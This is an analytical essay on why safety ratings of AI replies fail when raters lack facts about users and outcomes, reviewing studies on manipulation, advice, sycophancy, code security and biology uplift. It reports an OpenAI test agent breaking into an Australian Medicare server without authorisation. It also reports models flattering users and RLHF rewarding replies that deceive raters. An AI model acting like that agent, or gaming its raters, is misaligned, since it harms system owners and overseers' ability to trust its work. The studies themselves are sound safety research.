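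This is right for rules about conduct. A company can forbid its assistant from using guilt to keep people talking, and a reviewer can enforce that rule from transcripts without waiting for someone to be harmed. Before release, the model's behaviour may also be the only thing the company can observe reliably.

A rule about conduct can still depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a danger is exaggerated. One solution is a test in which the researchers already know those facts. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Zaman, Nordby and Heiding gave a model a product to sell and a record of the product's true features and known defects. A scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and a program compared the answers with the record.

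A company that knows the facts in one test still cannot tell from it how its model will behave elsewhere. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how manipulative they were in five tasks, including the sales task, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in sales. Six models are too few to measure any one of these correlations precisely, but it would be unwise to assume that a model that does not manipulate in one task will behave well in another. So even a company that cares only about conduct has to test its assistant in the kinds of conversation its users have.

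A process label is not enough to apply a rule that depends on effects. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban in the article, on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, also requires actual or likely significant harm.

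A process label covers only the first part of that test. Suppose an assistant makes users feel guilty for ending a conversation, and they stay for another two minutes. A rater could flag every such message, but two lost minutes are not significant harm. If an assistant calmly gives pensioners false figures about a risky fund and many of them move their savings into it, the harm could be severe, although the messages might contain none of DeepMind's eight cues. A rater who checked the figures could identify the deception, but to establish the harm, someone would also have to find out what the pensioners did with their money and what they would have done otherwise.

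The word "likely" makes the law easier to apply, because a regulator does not have to wait until someone has suffered significant harm. The regulator needs evidence about groups of users, such as how many would follow the advice and how much they would lose. Randomised experiments like DeepMind's can supply the first figure. They can't directly test for significant harm because inflicting it on participants would be unethical, so Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and invented products. A regulator would have to judge how far a result about a bonus of a few dollars applies to someone's savings.

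## Labels of harm in personal, medical and psychological advice

To label the painkiller reply harmful or harmless, a rater has to imagine who asked the question. One can test how much this matters by keeping the reply the same and changing what the rater knows about the user. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, did this with advice about health and money, although their rater was a language model. (The conference version of the paper has the title *Safe for Whom?*)

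Researchers prepared 48 questions modelled on Reddit posts, such as how to lose weight without a gym and whether to pay off debt or invest. None contained personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. For each theme, people who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. They described each client on 14 points, including age, income, debt, health and family. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once. OpenAI's o3 then scored the replies for safety from 1 to 7, both for a generic user and for particular clients.

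| Average safety score, range across the three models | Health | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Generic user | 5.0 to 5.1 | 4.6 to 5.0 |
| Low-vulnerability client | 5.1 to 5.4 | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability client | 4.0 to 4.5 | 4.4 to 4.9 |
| High-vulnerability client | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.9 to 3.2 |

On the scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". Scores for a generic user fall between those for users with low and medium vulnerability, as if the judge had scored the advice for someone fairly comfortable.

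One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The reply about losing weight without a gym recommended eating a bit less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. That is ordinary advice, but Kempermann and colleagues explain that such tracking can trigger a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia. The reply told people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end.

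Their other published case is less convincing. A father of two who earns $18,000 a year from gig work and owes $3,500 on credit cards asks what to do with a small inheritance. The reply tells him to put the money in a savings account while he decides, and then to pay off high-interest debt. The researchers object that the account would earn about 4% while his debt costs him more than 20%, but the reply suggests the account only as a temporary place for the money. Their complaint that terms like "CD ladder" might put him off is fairer.

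The size of the two-point drop is also open to doubt. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human experts' scores. The instructions for scoring a particular client allowed the judge to take off a point if the client had many constraints and add one if the client had strong resources, so part of the drop may come from the instructions. The instructions also reserved the top marks for safeguards tailored to the client, which a model could hardly provide without knowing who was asking. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because anyone who learned about the anorexia would worry more about the diet advice.

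Even with a profile, the judge was assessing what would happen if someone followed the advice, because no real person had. The researchers also chose the clients to illustrate levels of vulnerability, so we can't use the scores to estimate how often a label for a generic user would be wrong for the people who ask these questions.

### Putting the facts in the question

Real users might mention the debt or the anorexia themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular users of language models per theme which facts they would be most likely to include. They also asked 10 professionals per theme which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money. The researchers then added one, three or five facts about a client to each question, collected new replies and scored them with and without the full profile.

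With no facts in the question, the two scores for highly vulnerable clients differed by 2.1 to 2.2 points for health and 1.7 to 1.9 for money. When the question included the five facts that professionals ranked highest, the gap fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 points for health and between 0.7 and 0.9 for money. The gap for money therefore fell by about half or more, although the paper calls the impact of disclosure minimal.

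A gap of 0.7 or 0.8 may also be about as small as this method can produce. The scores for low-vulnerability clients differed by that much even with five facts in the question, apparently because the measure counts differences in either direction. With those facts, the gap for vulnerable clients came close to the gap for low-vulnerability clients on money, but remained nearly twice as large on health.

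Perhaps a few figures cover most of what matters in a decision about debt, while a health question can depend on almost anything in a person's life. The professionals' rankings of which facts matter fit this explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their agreement was 0.84 for managing debt and 0.15 for drinking, drugs and other risky habits. A project that wanted to give its raters the relevant facts about a drinker would first have to decide which facts are relevant.

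These results also depend on what people said they would disclose. A teenager who wants to lose weight again may well leave out the anorexia, just as the woman with the sore knee left out her blood thinner.

### What psychiatrists disagree about

A specialist might make up for missing facts with experience. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three certified psychiatrists agreed about replies to people in distress. The researchers wrote 90 messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the message described it. Four language models answered every message, and each psychiatrist rated all 360 replies on eight aspects of safety and quality, using the same instructions.

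The psychiatrists agreed poorly. The *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when raters always give the same scores, was between 0.087 and 0.295, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. Like alpha, this statistic can be low simply because the items are similar, but similar items would not explain why some psychiatrists gave consistently higher scores than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD. On one aspect, their agreement was worse than chance, with Krippendorff's alpha at −0.203.

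Jafari and colleagues then interviewed the three psychiatrists and found that each had a coherent approach to clinical work, but that they differed in whether they gave most weight to safety, to keeping the patient engaged, or to the patient's culture. The researchers conclude that the disagreement comes from these different approaches and that better measurement would not resolve it. If they are right, averaging the three scores produces a compromise that none of the psychiatrists would endorse.

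They also mention that the raters lacked the patient's history, posture and body language, which a clinician normally has, and that the same reply may help one person and harm another. But all three psychiatrists lacked the same facts, and the researchers had invented the messages, so there were no real patients to know about. As with the self-harm question in *PLURIHARMS*, the missing facts could have made the raters disagree only by leading them to picture different people.

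Suppose someone hints at suicide and the reply immediately gives a crisis line number. One psychiatrist pictures a person in danger tonight and rates the reply highly. Another pictures a lonely person who will feel dismissed and close the chat, and rates it poorly. The second psychiatrist's rating depends on a fact, how many people close the chat, and she might change it if she learned that almost everyone stays. In an interview, however, the two would sound as if they had different values, because the first would probably talk about safety and the second about engagement.

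Different guesses about the patient probably don't fully explain the disagreement. In field trials of the American diagnostic manual, cited by Jafari and colleagues, clinicians examined real patients, yet their agreement on some diagnoses was as low as 0.20. To separate the effect of guesses from that of the psychiatrists' frameworks, researchers could attach a detailed patient history to half of the messages. Any disagreement that the histories removed would have come from different guesses, and most of the rest from the frameworks. The study shows that trained experts can disagree this much, but it included only three psychiatrists, so it can't establish how much psychiatrists generally disagree.

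Agreement is also poor outside psychiatry. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) needed a detector for harmful advice, so they had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade about 6,700 replies from 0 ("safe") to 4 ("severely harmful"). Agreement between graders, measured by *Cohen's kappa* (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject. For the final grades, the team excluded the graders who agreed least and removed the replies on which the rest still disagreed. They then trained a language model on the remaining 6,274.

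This detector was 96% accurate at telling safe replies from harmful ones, but that test left out the middle grade, and the team had already discarded the most disputed replies. When the detector had to pick the exact grade, it was right 70% of the time. The 96% figure alone does not show how little the experts had agreed.

### What people did with the advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of AI, built the detector for a randomised trial. In July 2025, 2,302 people who were broadly representative of UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. About one in nine, the control group, discussed a hobby or interest instead. Two to three weeks later, 95% of participants answered follow-up questions.

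Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had mostly received tips about their hobbies. When the researchers gave the model personal information about the user, the share rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

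Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, symptoms and other aspects of life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed the advice may have been more motivated to begin with, or more inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

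The trial does not show that the advice was useless. The control group also talked to a chatbot and often took its advice, so the trial did not measure how people would have fared without a conversation. A general well-being score can also miss the effects of a particular piece of advice. The woman with the sore knee could sleep well and feel cheerful for three weeks while taking a painkiller that put her at risk of a bleed.

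The researchers also looked for individuals whose mental health had worsened. About 6% to 8% of people in each group crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or reported clearly worse symptoms. The rates were similar with and without personal advice, which suggests that the advice had no large overall effect. But as with the two drugs that had the same survival rate, similar rates could also arise if the advice harmed some people and protected about as many others.

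The trial recorded both harm labels and outcomes, but the researchers could not connect them. The detector screened every reply during the conversations, and the system replaced flagged replies before participants saw them. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of everything the model wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply. Removing these replies was responsible, but it means that nobody can check whether they would have hurt anyone. Even if participants had seen them, 22 people are less than 1% of the sample, and a few extra cases of harm would not have stood out from the 6% to 8% of participants who got worse anyway.

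Participants also rated the advice on qualities such as how safe, valuable and surprising it was, and whether they intended to follow it. Their intention was the best predictor of whether they later followed it, and surprising advice was slightly more likely to be followed. Once the analysis accounted for intention, ratings of safety and value did not detectably improve the prediction. They may still have mattered, because someone who thinks advice is valuable will usually intend to follow it. People who follow advice may not benefit from it, however.

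Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial, in which people used a chatbot for four weeks. In the updated version of their paper, they report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The trial compared different ways of using a chatbot, but it had no group without one, so it could not show whether people would have been better off not using it.

### Replies that people like and what they do to a quarrel

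Users may sometimes rate harmful advice highly or helpful advice poorly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement or flattery, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases where the forum had decided the poster was at fault.

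They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, participants rated the reply or conversation, how right they felt they had been, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

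| Effect of flattery on | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Feeling of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher, even though these replies made them 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. Ranking the two versions by users' ratings would have put the flattering one first in all three experiments.

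A narrower label would have worked better. Readers can often tell from the text whether a reply approves of the user's conduct, and someone who recorded only that would have known which version left people less willing to apologise. The mistake is to treat people's ratings of a reply's quality as a measure of whether it benefited them.

The participants reported their willingness straight after the exchange, and nobody followed up to see whether they apologised. The closest thing to behaviour was a letter to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. (The researchers tried neutral replies and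 found that people often read them as approval.)

Whether a lower willingness to apologise counts as harm depends on who was at fault. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due in the imagined disputes, but the researchers had only one person's account of each real conflict. An employee who stops wanting to apologise to a bullying manager, for example, may be better off. Cheng also worries about people losing the ability to handle uncomfortable situations (Stanford University, 2026), but a single conversation can't test that.

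### When the model knows but the user does not find out

Medical questions often have answers that doctors can agree on, which should make advice easier to grade. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the people who consult it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person should consider. Then 1,298 people in the UK played the patient. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home.

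Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these people did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

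The information got lost at two points. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, much less often than when they were given the full scenario. Users then often left the correct suggestion out of their answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of them relevant, and users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

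A rater would struggle to detect either loss. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The researchers could see what was missing because they had the scenario. A rater with only the transcript might see a vague complaint and a reasonable reply. The second loss happened after the conversation ended, so the transcript would not show it.

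An expert could catch some of the other failures from the text. Two users sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would recognise the second reply as dangerous without knowing anything else about the patient.

Bean and colleagues also compared the users' results with the models' scores on exam questions about the same topics. The exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons and were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. Language models playing the patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to real people's. A developer relying on either test could have predicted little about which scenarios would give users trouble.

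The participants were not ill, and people in real pain may describe their symptoms more carefully, or less. Developers have also replaced these models with much stronger ones, which may ask better questions. The study compared participants' choices in a role play with doctors' answers and did not measure anyone's health. But the doctors knew every fact in the scenario, so they were better placed to judge than a rater reading a transcript.

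### Ratings and outcomes from the same replies

To check whether a harm label is right, researchers need both the label and the outcome for the same reply. Some studies come closer to having both than others.

| Study | Judgment of the replies or models | What followed | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempermann and colleagues | Automated safety scores, with and without a user profile | Nothing, because the users were invented | None |
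| Jafari and colleagues | Psychiatrists' ratings | Nothing, because the patients were invented | None |
| Luettgau and colleagues, harm labels | Automated labels based on expert grades | Well-being after two to three weeks | None, because the system removed flagged replies |
| Luettgau and colleagues, users' ratings | Ratings of safety, value and other qualities | Whether people said they followed the advice | Same conversations |
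| Cheng and colleagues | Users' ratings of quality | Willingness to repair a relationship, minutes later | Same replies |
| Bean and colleagues | Models' exam scores | Choices in a role play | Same models and topics, different questions |

Combining results from different rows does not show whether the labels were accurate, even when both rows are about the UK trial. The trial's experts and detector found very little harmful advice, and its participants were, on average, no worse off weeks later. But the average could also stay the same if unflagged advice harmed some participants and helped others as much, and the labels would then be wrong about everyone it harmed.

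## Which kinds of evaluation are most affected

Harm from advice is hard to label because the label depends heavily on what happens in private over the weeks after the conversation. A rater can much more easily judge whether a reply contains an insult. Four questions help show how much missing facts affect a particular evaluation.

1. *Does the label's definition require an outcome?* "Harmed the user" does, and "contains an insult" does not.
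2. *How many of the deciding facts are in the transcript?* The painkiller reply is hard to label because the user's blood thinner is not.
3. *How soon and how cheaply can someone check the outcome?* A programmer can run a test in seconds, but finding out about a bleed means calling the user weeks later.
4. *Does the system gain by looking good to the rater?* If a developer keeps whichever model gets the best ratings, and a model can look better than it is, the raters' mistakes will tend to favour the models that exploit them.

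How much an evaluation is affected depends on the label as well as the subject. A rater can easily judge whether the assistant was polite about the sore knee, but whether it caused a bleed is one of the hardest labels to assign.

### Insults and slurs

Suppose a user says she forgot to save her essay, and the assistant replies that only an idiot would do that. A rater can recognise the insult without knowing how the user reacts, because it is an insult even if she laughs. A model has few ways to seem inoffensive while being offensive, although raters may miss a coded slur they don't know. Raters from the group it targets are more likely to recognise it.

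Raters can still lack relevant facts. For example, a comedian may ask a model for jokes in her own voice that use a reclaimed slur, without mentioning which group she belongs to. But Sandri and colleagues found that raters disagree about offensive language mostly because their own views differ. A project can deal with those differences without tracking what happens to anyone afterward.

Claims about the effects of offensive language are much harder to judge. A rater can see that a reply belittles a religious group, but not whether it will distress a reader, drive her off a website or encourage someone to attack her. The InstructGPT team asked raters about wording to avoid such guesses, but anyone who reports the share of belittling replies as a rate of harm is again assuming effects that the raters could not see.

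### Claims with a source at hand

A user pastes in the leaflet for her painkiller and asks whether it warns against combining the drug with any other medicines. The assistant says it doesn't. The rater has the same leaflet, finds the paragraph about blood thinners and marks the answer wrong. The check takes a minute, and the rater doesn't need to know anything about the user.

Checking a summary against its source takes longer if the source is a 200-page report. A hurried rater may read only the passages that the model quotes, and a model that quotes selectively will then look accurate. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the rater can notice a missing warning only by reading the part of the source that contains it.

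The label also covers less than people may assume. An answer can match an out-of-date leaflet perfectly and still be false, and a true answer about the leaflet may not help a user who doesn't know that one of her pills is a blood thinner.

### Software that works but is not secure

A program can do everything its user asked for and still let an intruder in. To call it insecure, a reviewer needs to show only that someone could break in, not that anyone has, and most of the evidence for that is in the code. So a reviewer who misses a flaw usually had the facts needed to find it, unlike the rater of the painkiller reply.

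People often miss such flaws. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two programming tasks, one with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to write a program that connects securely to a server, and the other was to write a desktop program that counts the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. The developers knew that the researchers would assess whether the programs were secure as well as whether they worked.

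All 44 developers got the connection task working. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 succeeded with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it. But none of the assessed programs was fully secure. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the name on the server's certificate matched the intended server, which could let an attacker pose as that server. Most of the developers were still confident. Only four of the 44 disagreed that they had solved the connection task securely, and only seven disagreed for the Gmail task.

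These developers were judging their own work, and independent reviewers might have been harsher. "Fully secure" was also a demanding standard. Two researchers checked each program against a list of known mistakes, including missing precautions that an attacker might not be able to exploit. They agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.97), but they did not try to break into the programs.

The study also gives some evidence that a reader who looks for the flaws can find them. When the researchers asked Copilot to review the connection programs for security, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or possibly outdated encryption and added 42% of the missing name checks. It did much worse on the Gmail programs, where it offered no help with several of the mistakes.

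Developers may worry about security in general but pay little attention to it while coding. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that most of its 14 developers said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. In coding sessions, however, none of them mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, and only two noticed a security problem that nobody had pointed out.

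Specialists with a checklist do better. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), three security experts classified 300 pieces of code as secure or insecure, and their verdicts matched those of three automated tools 87.3% of the time. Agreement was 94.2% for injection flaws, where an attacker hides a command in data, because these leave a recognisable pattern in the code. It fell to 81.6% for flaws in login checks and 78.1% for flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The safety of such code can depend on parts of the system that a short extract leaves out.

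Researchers can also test a program by attacking it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes a benchmark called BaxBench that runs complete attacks on server programs written by models. The attacks succeeded on about half of the programs that worked correctly, so someone who checked only whether the programs worked would have missed these security flaws.

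An attack can prove that a program is insecure, but not that it is secure, and different tests catch different flaws. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compares C++ programs written by AI and by people. Its tools include a formal checker, which searches mathematically for ways a program could go wrong, and sanitizers, which detect errors while it runs. The checker flagged 1,160 programs that the sanitizers did not, and the sanitizers flagged 537 that the checker did not. The AI's code did worse than the human code with the sanitizers but better with the checker. A team that reports one "tested security" score therefore has to say which test it used.

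If users choose a coding assistant because its programs run, the assistant can be rewarded for writing working code without being rewarded for including a certificate check that nobody notices. But a developer who suspects that such a check is missing can run the attacks it should block that same afternoon.

### Dangerous biological knowledge

Safety teams want to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. An expert can read the model's answers and judge whether they are correct and complete. But whether the answers help also depends on what the untrained person can do in a laboratory and how far she would have got with a search engine.

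AI models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models also help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

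Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The staff gave them goals but no instructions. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus carrying a gene for green fluorescent protein. The people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a companion study, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated success in both groups and expected a large benefit from AI, which this result did not show. Their errors suggest that knowing the subject is not enough to predict what beginners will manage, but they don't show how accurately an expert would grade a single answer, because the predictions were about a whole trial.

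Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a drop of about a quarter) to 2.62.

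Other results also suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

An expert who read the conversations could have explained some of this. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a molecular biologist could spot. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. For the cell-growing task, participants got usable instructions from the models, but the expert would have had to guess whether they could keep the cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because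 beginners can watch someone else do the work.

The trial also left out some of what a real attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Running the full test would be unethical, so even a good trial measures a proxy for the outcome that matters.

This trial also can't establish what current models do. It used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Developers have since released much more capable models, and people have had more practice using them. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually can't wait that long for results, so it has to rely on expert ratings and written tests, even though their connection with success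 in the laboratory is in doubt.

### Agents acting on real systems

An *agent* is a model that can act as well as write, for instance by running commands or opening websites. In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

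Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare site's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

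A rater who received only the agent's answer, say a few paragraphs with figures on medicine spending, could have judged whether it was clear and compared its figures with published ones. If a figure came from a non-public file, she would not have found it in any published table and might have assumed the agent had made it up. If all the figures were public and correct, she would have had no reason to suspect anything. A test that scored only the answer would have rewarded the agent for finding the figures, however it got them.

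A rater who had the log of the agent's commands and understood them could have applied the label "unauthorised access" the same day, because that label does not require that anyone suffered. After OpenAI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) that evaluators have to examine the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because the danger in that case developed over several steps.

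But someone has to read the logs, and people cannot do that when there are too many records. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told US senators that agents often act too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

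Even a careful reader of the log would have seen only one side of what happened. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or kept a way back in. To check that, investigators would want the server's own records, which belonged to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. But the agency did not know it had anything to investigate, because the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

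OpenAI told the agency about the breach on 10 September, about twelve weeks after it happened, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Agency staff first saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in the site on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. If it finds any, raters may already have given good marks to those agents' answers.

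### Putting the fields in order

The table at the end of this section ranks nine kinds of evaluation by how badly a lack of facts affects labels from raters who read only the transcript or, for agents, only the final answer. The ranking does not account for how much damage a wrong label could do. No study has compared all nine on a common scale, so the order is a judgment, and some of the rankings are close.

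Honesty comes soon after software because its definition does not require an outcome. The speaker's belief is hidden, but researchers can easily ask a model the same question with and without pressure. Manipulation is harder to evaluate because successful influence does require an outcome. It still comes before biology because an experiment can measure changes of belief within minutes, whereas the biology trial took eight weeks and required a laboratory. Someone who cared only about manipulative wording would rank manipulation higher.

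Where agents rank depends most on what the rater receives. If she had a complete log and enough time to read it, she could judge many of an agent's actions about as well as a reviewer judges code, and agents would move up to around fourth. A rater who receives only the answer may see nothing of what the agent did. Advice still ranks below agents because no log records what a user did after closing the chat, whereas an investigator can examine a server after a breach.

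The last kind of evaluation concerns long-term dependence. Suppose the woman with the sore knee starts asking the assistant about every ache and gradually stops talking to her pharmacist. Each conversation might deserve a good rating, and the loss would appear only over months, in things she no longer does. To measure it, a researcher would also need to follow similar people who didn't use the assistant, which the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues did not do. A model that encourages dependence could also get higher ratings, because users may prefer it, as they preferred the flattering model in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

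| Place | What the rater judges | Reason for the place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least affected) | Insults and slurs | The offence is mostly in the wording. | Judgment, supported by evidence that most disagreement is about values |
| 2 | Claims with a source at hand | The rater can compare the claim with the source, though she may miss omissions. | Judgment |
| 3 | Security of software | Readers overlook flaws, but most are in the code and tests can quickly find many of them. | Evidence from developers, experts and attacks on programs |
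| 4 | Honesty | The speaker's belief is hidden, but repeated questions offer a cheap, imperfect check. | Evidence that people detect lies poorly; judgment about how well the check captures belief |
| 5 | Manipulation | Raters can recognise open tactics, but need an experiment to know whether anyone was influenced. | Evidence that labels and influence can diverge; judgment in placing it ahead of biology |
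| 6 | Dangerous biological knowledge | Experts can find errors in an answer, but only slow laboratory trials show what a beginner can do with it. | One trial with mid-2025 models; judgment about the exact place |
| 7 | Agents' actions, from the final answer alone | The deciding facts are in the agent's log and on other people's computers. | One well-documented case; judgment about the exact place |
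| 8 | Personal, medical and psychological advice | The label depends on who the user is, what she does next and what would have happened otherwise. | Evidence that safety scores change with the user's profile; judgment in placing it below agents |
| 9 (most affected) | Long-term dependence | It develops over many conversations, each of which may look fine. | Judgment |

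## What happens when models are trained on these labels

Labels that are good enough for measuring a model can still cause trouble when a developer trains the model on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 of an assistant's replies about painkillers includes the phrase "since you're otherwise healthy". The assistant has no information about the user's health, but raters take the phrase as fact and score these replies two points higher out of ten. This raises the assistant's average score by only 0.02 points, which hardly matters when comparing it with another assistant. But training makes high-scoring replies more common. If the phrase ends up in every reply, it raises the average by two points without reducing the number of users who have a bleed.

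A reply can earn a better rating by improving the user's outcome or by improving only the rater's estimate of it. For example, asking what other medicines the user takes may prevent a bleed, while calling her healthy only makes the rater less worried about one. Raters may reward both replies, so ratings and safety can rise together for a while, but they diverge when reassuring the rater is easier than protecting the user.

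### Apparent value and true value

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the general name for the kind of training that the InstructGPT team used. Let $s$ be the true course of events, including whatever happens out of the rater's sight, and let $o$ be what she observes. She can't see $s$, so she holds a belief $B(s\mid o)$, which is the probability she gives to each possible course of events after seeing $o$. Let $G(s)$ be how good the events really are. If the same events always look the same to her, we can write $o=O(s)$, and the apparent value of $s$ is

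$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The apparent value of a record, $G_{\text{obs}}$, is the average true value of everything the rater thinks might have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. When she compares two records, she tends to prefer the one with the higher apparent value, and she does so more reliably when the gap is wider. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The training then selects the behaviour with the highest average apparent value.

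The rater's *overestimation* of a course of events is $\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$, and her *underestimation* is $\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}})$. In the painkiller example, $s$ includes whether the user takes a blood thinner. Calling the user healthy makes the rater think it less likely that the user takes one, which raises $G_{\text{obs}}$ but doesn't change $G$.

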